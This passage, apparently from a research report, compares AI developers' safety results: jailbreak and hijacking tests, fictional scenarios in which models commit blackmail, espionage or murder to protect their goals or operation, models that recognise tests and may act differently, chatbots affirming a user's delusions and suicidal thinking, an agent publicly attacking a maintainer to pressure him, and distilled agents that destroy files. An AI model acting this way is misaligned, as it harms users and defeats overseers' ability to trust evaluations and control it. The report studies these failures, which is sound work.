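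The grader missed 24.7% of Gemini's harmful responses and 23.0% of those from Grok 4.3, the version before 4.5, so it didn't favour either model. Its miss rate for Claude and GPT is unknown because the human reviewers found no harmful responses from them in the sample. The grader could have missed harmful responses from those two models in particular without the check revealing it, but its miss rate would have to be very high to explain 0 against 385.

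### Google beside xAI

In these tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro is much closer to Grok than to Claude and GPT, so the gap does not separate established companies from newcomers. Google has been building AI for longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, and it can afford the same safeguards.

Grok 4.5 was still weaker than Gemini. About 5–8% of random attacks were universal against Grok, compared with about 1–3% against Gemini (95% confidence intervals), and outside biology Grok cost one-half to one-third as much to break. But the two models failed in the same areas. Across the ten combinations of model and area, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert mostly exploited weak points that the random search had already found.

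Filters explain part of the pattern. Timm and colleagues recorded how many of the plain requests each company blocked before its model produced anything. In biology, where no model broke, all four companies blocked at least 80%. In hacking, Anthropic blocked every request, and OpenAI blocked 81% of the technical ones and 94% of the openly harmful ones. Google and xAI blocked none, though Google evidently knows how to build such a filter.

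However, a filter on incoming requests is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. xAI blocked 39% of chemical requests, yet chemistry was still the cheapest area in which to break Grok 4.5. OpenAI blocked almost no chemical requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted attacks in that area, presumably because of refusals trained into the model or checks later in the process. Timm and colleagues credit Anthropic and OpenAI with more than a year of work on several layers of defence, starting in May and July 2025 respectively. That work fits the results better than company age or size does.

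Gemini has also done poorly in other tests. It had the highest ASR in the hijacking competition. In Cisco (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's ASR was 55 points higher for attacks spread over a conversation than for single-message attacks, the largest increase of any model tested.

OpenAI's safety lead on text doesn't extend to every product. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard got Grok to produce graphic images with a jailbreak that had already worked on ChatGPT.

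### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.5's predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was no better or worse than Grok 4.3, and overall the random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, already had none.

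xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. The company reports a mixed result on jailbreaks in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). On its main collection of jailbreaks, the compliance rate fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04%. On StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

SpaceXAI's 0.73% attack success rate for Grok 4.5 and FAR.AI's finding of hundreds of attacks that worked at least three quarters of the time on the same model can both be true. SpaceXAI reports the rate across a whole collection of attacks, while FAR.AI looks for the ones that work. A collection of mostly failed attacks can have a very low average and still contain one that almost always succeeds. An attacker will use the best attack available, so FAR.AI's result is the better guide to the danger.

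In the same card, Grok does better than its rivals on hacking requests. On a test that SpaceXAI built, with each company's usual safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful and dual-use requests (dual-use requests could serve either attack or defence), compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok refused none of the harmless tasks. But the test mixes openly harmful requests with ambiguous ones, which a company may reasonably decide to help with. It also measures only how Grok behaves when nobody is attacking it, which has not been its main problem.

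The strongest outside evidence for Grok 4.6 is in biology. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested whether models could spot dangerous work disguised as ordinary research. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 was the best of the models tested at refusing such tasks while still completing routine ones. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, whereas the other models relied overwhelmingly on outside moderation. A year earlier, Grok 4 had needed a system prompt to refuse reliably. LatchBio's result also differs from FAR.AI's finding that xAI blocked most biology requests to Grok 4.5 before the model saw them, perhaps because LatchBio's tasks were disguised well enough to pass a filter.

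FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear, but the latest Grok model in its report is Grok 4.5. The available comparison for Grok 4.7 is the undated *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, which scores models on their resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31, behind two Claude models and just ahead of GPT-5.4 (93.21) and Claude Opus 5 (93.05). These differences are too small to establish an order, but the scores suggest that Grok has caught up in resisting common attacks, the kind FAR.AI used to break Grok 4.5. However, F5 Labs uses its own attacks and doesn't report the cost of finding one that works reliably. No Google model is in the top ten.

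## Do challengers trail on safety measures other than refusing harmful requests?

Challengers trail on some other safety measures, but so does Google. Testers have compared how models act when nobody asks for anything harmful, how they treat a user who is losing touch with reality, and how well they resist hijacking by many human attackers. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI were usually the safest, as they were in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. Google's Gemini did about as badly as xAI's Grok with the delusional user, and an older Gemini finished last in the hijacking competition, behind every challenger.

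### Blackmail, espionage and murder

AI agents sometimes do harm that no user or attacker requested. Anthropic (2026) cites an agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

Anthropic's misalignment test creates this kind of pressure on purpose. It places a model in a fictional scenario that threatens its goals or its continued operation, and the tester counts how often the model responds by doing something harmful. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this kind on 22 models from nine developers. The scenarios gave the models an opportunity to commit blackmail, espionage or murder. The testers also varied the instructions from safety-focused to permissive, and one version told the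 model that no human would review its actions.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) took the harmful action 0–1% of the time under every set of instructions. DeepSeek V3.2 took it up to 100% of the time in the murder scenario. OpenAI and Anthropic were also far ahead of DeepSeek in the jailbreak tests. But V3.2 is older than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the result may not apply to DeepSeek's current models. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained their models on similar scenarios, in which case the near-zero rates are weaker evidence of how those models would behave in unfamiliar situations.

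Anthropic ran simulations in summer 2026 on models from six developers, including Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It says the results are what it found when it actively looked for serious misbehaviour. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but it is a weak basis for ranking developers because the researchers may search harder or more skilfully on some models than on others.

Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, also adapted Anthropic's test. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, its headline result was on evaluation awareness, or how often each model recognised the test. Claude Opus 4.5 did so nearly 80% of the time, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. The article gives no rates of harmful action for any of the four, so it doesn't show which one behaved worst.

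### Why awareness makes a good score harder to read

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The measured rate of harmful action mixes two rates:

measured rate = *w* × (rate when the model recognises the test) + (1 − *w*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Here *w* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. In the worst case, the model does harm only in the other runs, and its harm rate in those runs is the measured rate divided by (1 − *w*). The table applies this to Neo Research's awareness figures, using a hypothetical measured harm rate of 5% for each model.

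| Model | Awareness | Runs out of 100 that the model took as real | Worst-case harm rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 80% | 20 | 25% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 40 | 12.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% | 61 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% | 83 | 6% |

With the same measured score, Claude could be four times as harmful in real use as V4 Pro. A perfect score is also weaker evidence of safety for a model that is aware of being tested. If Claude did no harm in 100 runs, only about 20 would count as realistic tests, and a model with a true harm rate of nearly 14% would still do no harm in 20 runs about 5% of the time. For V4 Pro, with 83 realistic runs, the equivalent harm rate is 3.5%.

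Models' awareness of being tested affects incumbents' results at least as much as challengers', because it casts doubt on good scores and the incumbents have them. The 0–1% rates for Claude and GPT models in *From 8B to Frontier* could reflect safe behaviour, recognition of a well-known type of test, or both. Telling a model that nobody will review its actions doesn't show which, because the model can still guess that the scenario is invented. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7, two of Anthropic's strongest models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test.

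A bad score is easier to interpret than a good one, but it can still mislead. A model that treats a scenario as fiction might misbehave because the story seems to call for a villain, and the test would then overstate the danger.

It is also unclear what Neo Research's percentages count. The Next Web says that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, AI Safety Speaker events' notice for a talk by the lab's founder, Clement Neo, says only that the model "exhibited evaluation awareness" in 60% of test instances. The difference matters for V4 Pro because its written reasoning showed that it recognised the scenario as fictional but didn't consistently act on that. If the score requires both recognition and a change in behaviour, V4 Pro's 17% understates how often it recognised the test. If the score requires only recognition,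 the claim that models adjust their behaviour needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of harm rates in aware and unaware runs.

Neo Research attributes V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning, not better principles. The Next Web adds that more capable models have consistently shown more awareness, so the problem should grow as challengers catch up. Its headline is about Chinese models, although an American model scored highest. Clement Neo attributes the contrast to Western companies investing heavily in research on this risk while Chinese companies have concentrated on capability. That may be true, but it doesn't help interpret Claude's score.

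Treating awareness as a safety ranking would put Claude worst and DeepSeek best, the reverse of their order on jailbreak tests. Neo Research's own jailbreak test agreed with other testers' findings on DeepSeek. A well-known three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max.

### A user who believes the world is a simulation

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), from the City University of New York and King's College London, tested whether models go along with a user's delusions and whether longer conversations make this more likely. Some people have developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and lawsuits allege that the chatbots encouraged them. Refusal tests mostly miss this kind of harm because the user usually isn't asking for anything forbidden.

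The researchers first created a 116-turn conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant. One of them played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot went along with him, and by the end it had taken a name and claimed to be conscious. The team then sent test messages to five models with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116, presenting the earlier turns as the model's own past conversation.

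The 16 test messages included plans to stop psychiatric medication, to hide beliefs from a doctor and to cut off family, and one expressed suicidal intentions in metaphor. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each response scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as directing the user to outside help. The averages were:

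| Model | Risk (lower is safer) | Safety (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The top three models in the table were each significantly worse than the bottom two, but differences within each group were not statistically significant. The team tested this by ranking the five models on each of the 12 messages that it used at all three lengths. The test statistic for risk was 40.55, and an identical ranking on every message would have given 12 × (5 − 1) = 48, so the models came out in much the same order from one message to the next. With only 12 messages, though, the study could easily miss a moderate difference between Grok and Gemini.

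The delusion study's ranking matches FAR.AI's jailbreak results, with Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead, then Google, then xAI. GPT-4o did badly in both the delusion study and Cisco's early test, so OpenAI's score depends heavily on which model is tested. The delusion study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired the model in 2026.

Conversation length changed the results as much as the choice of model did. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with partial history and 2.12 with full history. Grok's score started at 1.65 and didn't change significantly. A test that used only opening messages would have made GPT-4o look much safer than Grok, but with full history GPT-4o's score was above Grok's overall average. Claude and GPT-5.2 became more protective as the conversation went on, so short tests may understate the gap between safe and unsafe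 models.

The study has some weaknesses. The team collected one response for each combination of model, message and length, and a single rater scored 135 of the 195 responses, although raters agreed well on the ones they shared. When the team repeated two combinations five times each, the results were mostly stable. Claude took the same stance every time, while Grok affirmed the user's suicidal thinking four times and hedged once. Because another model wrote the conversation history, the study also can't show whether Claude or Grok would have let the conversation get that far.

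*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), which put 15 models through one scripted 30-message conversation, criticises Nicholls and colleagues for testing only five models, using a looser script and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The criticism about the number of models is fair. The looser script matters less than it sounds, because it varied only while the team was creating the conversation history, and all five models then received identical text. The third criticism seems overstated, because the chatbot in that history claims to be conscious, and two of the test messages are about its consciousness and its romantic feelings.

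Later studies found a similar order. *SimAI* (2026) used the same scoring with 42 simulated users on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. Claude was again the safest, but GPT-4o was riskier than Gemini, whereas Nicholls and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two. *DelusionEval* (2026) used 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. On its four measures of delusional content, the rates of harmful behaviour were 12–52% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32–69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62–85% for Grok 4.20. Claude's lead was smaller than in the role-played study, and its 52% rate on one measure shows that even the safer models often fail with real users' conversations.

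None of these comparisons includes results for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax, so the evidence that challengers trail on this kind of harm covers only xAI.

### 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models

The hijacking competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with UK AISI and several AI companies, included more developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models and that success rates differed sharply between models.

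The competition covered agents that use online services, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The site hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so a model was less likely to look weak only because people expected it to be. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their filters, so the results compare the models themselves, unlike CAISI's own hijacking tests.

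After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every competing model and two that hadn't competed, including Gemini 3 Pro. The middle column of the table uses the competition rate to show how many attempts would give an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success, assuming attempts are independent.

| Model | ASR in the competition | Attempts for an even chance | ASR on replayed attacks |
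|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | about 138 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | about 14 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 8 | 45% |

Claude and GPT models had lower attack success rates than the other families in the competition. That matches the jailbreak tests, but the rest of the ranking doesn't. On the replayed attacks, xAI's Grok 4 ranked with the GPT models, just behind Claude, although Holistic AI had found that jailbreaks worked on Grok 4 90% of the time. This fits xAI's claim that hijacking attacks on Grok 4 succeeded only 2% of the time on AgentDojo. A developer can evidently train a model well to ignore instructions planted by third parties but poorly to refuse malicious users.

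DeepSeek's result is more in line with the jailbreak tests. Participants hijacked V3.1 in every scenario it faced, which is consistent with CAISI's hijacking results for the same model. They also hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37. Gemini was more vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, than when it used online services, where 8.9% did. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 can't read images, so they skipped the screen-based scenarios, which makes Gemini's overall average less comparable with theirs. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by much less.

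In the replay, attacks that beat the strongest model also often worked on weaker ones, including the challengers' models, while attacks developed on weak models seldom worked on the strongest. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 44–81% of tries against each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

These rates don't estimate how often hijacking happens in practice, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely have these advantages. But a business agent may read thousands of outside messages a day, so even Claude's 0.5% rate is a real risk.

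The ranking also describes models from 2025, and Google's improvement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro shows how quickly one release can change it. According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan has continued the competition, with rounds as late as August 2026.

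## Does distillation pass on a teacher model's safety behaviour?

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), passes on only part of the teacher's safety behaviour. In controlled experiments, students trained on harmless answers usually complied with more harmful requests afterwards. Students trained on a teacher's refusals became safer in some cases and less safe in others. Some students also picked up unsafe habits from data that looked harmless, most clearly when teacher and student came from the same family of models. This matters for the safety gap between companies because some incumbents accuse challengers of distilling their models.

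### How a student learns from a teacher

The cheapest kind of distillation requires only the teacher's answers. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the responses and trains the student to reproduce them. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more likely.

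The other kind of distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that gives a word a 99% probability and one that gives it 51% can produce the same text, but the probabilities show how likely each was to choose a different word. This kind requires the teacher's weights or a service that reveals the probabilities. OpenAI doesn't reveal them for its reasoning model o1-mini, so researchers who used o1-mini as a teacher had only its answers.

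Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combined the teacher's probabilities with ready-made reference answers. Training minimised this loss, a number that falls as the student improves:

L = (1 − α)·L_CE + α·L_KD

L_CE, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log *q*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is a prompt, *y* is its reference answer and *q* is the probability the student gives to that answer. L_KD, the distillation loss, is the average of log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *q*(*y*|*x*) over answers the teacher would give, where *p* is the teacher's probability. This is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The team gave the two losses equal weight (α = 0.5).

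Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, and the reference answer uses the first word. Then L_CE is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, L_KD is about 0.09, and the total loss is 0.39. If the student matched the teacher exactly, L_KD would be zero, but L_CE would still be 0.36 and would keep pushing the student towards the reference answer. If only the teacher's answers are available, and not its probabilities, L_KD drops out and those answers serve as the reference.

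Most of the experiments below also used a cheaper form of training called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights *W*₀ frozen and trains a small addition to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*s*/*r*)·*BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, *s* scales the change, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can have. One of the teams discussed below trained only about 0.5% of its student models' parameters this way.

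### Training on harmless answers

Budathoki and colleagues started with small student models that already refused many harmful requests. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 3-billion-parameter one, and did the same with pairs of Gemma and Qwen models, training on about 11,000 harmless instructions. They then tested the students on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two public lists of harmful requests.

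The team ran each distillation twice, once in chat format and once without it. Chat format wraps each message in markers that show whether the user or the model is speaking. The table also includes students trained by ordinary fine-tuning, with no teacher, on the same data in chat format.

| Student and test | ASR before | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, no chat format |
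|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Distillation in chat format made every student less safe on both tests, but the teacher was often not the cause. Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both tests lost about as much safety from ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher. In these cases, the cause was further training on data in which the right response was always to help. Only Llama on HarmBench did much worse with a teacher than without one.

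That Llama result is also the least stable in the study. With two other versions of the distillation loss, Llama's HarmBench rate was about 26% in chat format and 12.5% without it, instead of 40% and 30%. HarmBench used 1,600 prompts, so chance variation in the prompts can't explain differences that large. Distillation in chat format roughly doubled Llama's rate under every version, but 40% is the highest of these results.

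Chat format had the largest effect when both teacher and student used it. If only one of them did, ASR rose by at most about two points on either test for Llama and Gemma. The researchers conclude that the student's format is the main driver, but their figures fit better with both formats mattering. Ordinary fine-tuning in chat format had raised Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench by 37 points, so a teacher that saw the text without chat format seems to have limited the rise in the student's ASR.

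Students trained without chat format learned less, and whether they kept their refusals depended on the format used in testing. Gemma's score on general instruction tasks rose from 22 to 30 with chat-format training but only to 24 without it. The researchers normally tested every student in chat format, as most people would use it. When they tested without chat format, the students trained that way complied on SORRY-Bench 13 to 21 points more often than the original models did. These students had lost refusals mainly in the format they trained in, while the students trained in chat format had lost them in both.

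To see what had changed inside the students, the team recorded each model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a "refusal direction", which separates the prompts that a model treats as harmful from the rest. After distillation in chat format, Gemma's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 with the original, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.99 after distillation without chat format. Adding the original direction back to the Gemma and Qwen students trained without chat format cut their attack success rate on 40 harmful prompts to zero.

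The refusal direction is only part of the explanation. The Llama student kept its direction almost intact without chat format (0.97), yet complied with 30% of HarmBench requests, more than twice the original rate.

### The distilled versions of R1

DeepSeek used distillation on a larger scale, training existing open-weight models on R1's output and releasing them alongside R1. Zhou and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version was less safe on four tests than Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. The table shows the share of unsafe responses from both models and from R1, the teacher.

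| Test | R1 (teacher) | Llama 3.3 70B (starting point) | Distilled R1 70B (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 48.4% | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 92.6% | 72.9% | 77.7% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 50.4% | 29.6% | 56.8% |
| Phishing a simulated victim | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

The difference between the student and its starting point on cyberattacks could be due to chance, because that test had only 377 prompts. On two tests the student was also less safe than its teacher, whereas it should have landed between its starting point and the teacher if distillation simply blended their behaviour. The extra training itself apparently removed some of the student's refusals, as it did in the small models. Zhou and colleagues offer the same explanation, but they had no control model given the same amount of training on other data.

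The loss of safety varied by type of request. The student was more than 20 points less safe than Llama on some types, including security risks, but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. It also became slightly more persuasive at phishing, scoring 1.96 out of 5 against Llama's 1.61. It was no more willing to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, fully answering 94.8% compared with Llama's 96.8%.

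The Spanish comparison of R1 with o3-mini also used a distilled 70B model, so its result partly reflects how distillation changed a Llama model.

### Training on refusals

If training on harmless answers weakens refusals, adding the teacher's refusals to the training data might restore them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with o1-mini as the teacher. They sent it about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then trained three small models on its responses. They tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data.

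The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts. All three students became less safe, although Llama's small rise in unsafe responses could be due to chance. The team then used another model to classify o1-mini's responses. It labelled 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which were safe but engaged with the request, for instance by discussing a violent period of history or staying inside a risky role-play. The last column shows results for students trained only on the simple refusals.

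| Student | Unsafe before | After all of o1-mini's responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rate halved after the boundary responses were removed, so a teacher's refusals can pass to a student. Gemma, which started closest to its teacher in safety, still ended more than twice as unsafe as it began. A plausible explanation is that the students learned from o1-mini to answer delicate questions but not to judge where to stop, as o1-mini does. But Zhang and colleagues call the filtering experiment preliminary, and they measured usefulness with school mathematics, on which every student got worse. Those scores can't show whether the students now refuse harmless requests too.

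Larger student models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same result (19.8%), so LoRA wasn't the cause.

Part of the rise in Qwen's unsafe share came from better language skills. Before training, many of its answers in Swahili and Javanese made no sense and counted as invalid, which made it look safer than it was. After training, the invalid share fell by about 10 percentage points and the unsafe share rose by a similar amount.

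The source of the refusals matters at least as much as their number. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of restoring refusals to reasoning models. SafeChain trains the student on reasoning and answers from the full R1. STAR-1 uses a larger teacher that reasons from written safety policies, and keeps only the 1,000 best examples. ThinkSafe, the paper's own method, uses no outside teacher. It tells the student that a prompt is harmful and should be refused, then trains the student on the resulting reasoning and refusal without the hint.

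| Student and test | ASR before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, HarmBench | 35.1% | 41.2% | 24.4% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, StrongREJECT | 4.5% | 39.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Distilled R1 8B, HarmBench | 52.3% | 44.5% | 21.3% | 27.1% |
| Distilled R1 8B, StrongREJECT | 54.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% | 26.5% |

Training on SafeChain's R1-generated data raised Qwen's attack success rate on StrongREJECT from under 5% to 39%, even though the data were meant to teach safety. R1 seldom refuses, and its safe answers may resemble the boundary responses that hurt Zhang's student models. STAR-1 helped both models with far fewer examples, so carefully selected distilled refusals can work.

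ThinkSafe's success suggests that the student often still knew how to refuse and only needed prompting. Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for preferring the student's own words. Let *a* be the share of the student's normal responses to a prompt that pass a safety filter. For any set of safe training responses,

KL(training responses ‖ student) = −log *a* + KL(training responses ‖ student's own safe responses)

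The left side measures how far training has to move the student. If half of the student's responses pass the filter, the first term on the right is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, whichever safe responses are chosen. The second term is zero only for the student's own safe responses, so an outside teacher adds to the distance unless its responses have the same distribution as those. ThinkSafe's hint on harmful prompts also shifts the student's responses, so its advantage on those prompts isn't guaranteed. A shorter distance doesn't guarantee better safety either, as STAR-1's better result on the distilled R1 shows.

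Refusals could transfer between model families, but the transfer could weaken reasoning. The smallest distilled R1's safety score improved by 14 points after it was trained on safety data from a similar-sized Qwen model. A Qwen model trained on the distilled R1's data lost 23 points on reasoning tests.

A safer teacher doesn't necessarily produce a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) paired seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each teacher saw a harmful prompt with the relevant safety policy and wrote out its reasoning and response. The students trained on the reasoning and response without seeing the policy, so that they would learn to apply it unprompted. Larger teachers responded more safely, but their students' safety didn't rise in proportion. Weak teachers also reduced students' general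 ability, by roughly half when a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained the 14-billion-parameter student.

The students' remaining failures seemed to come from their original models, even after the students had learned to reason like their teachers. The researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that a student that failed often responded safely on another try. Unsafe responses tended to leave the student's internal state closer to that of its original model. Choosing the response least like the original model cut ASR by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but reduced general ability by about 8% to 11%.

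Tests that count refusals can also miss harm that distillation adds to explanations. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a teacher's explanations of when it is legitimate to treat demographic groups differently. The students' judgements became much more accurate, but their explanations more often included stereotypes or other harmful content, even though the teacher had instructions to avoid it. For example, one student correctly said that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its religious education director, then added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations removed 73% of these cases, so developers can fix most of the problem, but only if they check the explanations as well as the judgements.

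### Unsafe traits in harmless data

In the examples so far, the training data differed visibly, in format or in how the teacher refused. A student may also pick up a trait that appears nowhere in the data. Researchers call this subliminal learning, after a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a student on them. The student then chose cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

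A shared base model, meaning the same starting weights, seems to matter for this, since Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student had one. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which digits it produces, and the student learns those digit patterns by copying the numbers. If both models began with the same weights, the internal change that produces the patterns is likely to bring the preference for cats with it. A student with different starting weights can learn the same patterns through changes unrelated to cats.

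To see whether lost refusals pass on in the same way, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' refusals by altering their internal activations. The teachers answered 1,000 harmless prompts. Students with the same base model trained on those answers, while control students trained on the unaltered teachers' answers to the same prompts. The team measured how much of the damage passed on:

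transfer ratio = (student's ASR − control student's ASR) ÷ (weakened teacher's ASR − normal teacher's ASR)

A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means the student lost as much as the teacher.

| Teacher's refusals | Llama 2 7B: teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Ratio | Qwen2.5 7B: teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Slightly weakened | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
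| Weakened | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strongly weakened | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Very strongly weakened | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Llama students kept their refusals until the teacher had lost nearly all of its own, while Qwen students lost theirs steadily. The test used 100 harmful requests, so the 60% could be from about 50% to 69%, still far above the control student's 6%. It is less certain that the transfer was subliminal, because a teacher that has lost its refusals may also answer harmless questions in a noticeably different style, and the team didn't test whether randomly altering the teacher had a similar effect.

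Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this in agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder options existed, had it plan 400 safe tasks, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. They then trained students on the remaining plans. Given ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs, which ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

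The 35.5% overstates the hidden transfer, because distillation alone made students more destructive when they had to commit to an action in one step. The researchers found this by training a student on plans from a teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions instead of deletion. The multi-step test, where agents could look around before acting, gives stronger evidence. In that test, the effect of distillation alone vanished, but the deletion habit remained. Among students of the deletion-trained teacher, 33.9% of attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

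The filter itself may have left a pattern in the plans it kept. In one run it discarded 336 of the biased teacher's 400 plans but kept nearly all of the plans from unbiased teachers. The surviving plans contained no deletion, but they were an unusual selection, which inspecting them one at a time wouldn't reveal.

Dang and colleagues also distilled from a Llama teacher into a Qwen student. The average student was more destructive than its original model in every pairing they report, which seems to include this one. That would be surprising if subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. But the comparison includes the general effect of distillation, so it doesn't show that the Llama teacher's tendency to delete passed to the Qwen student.

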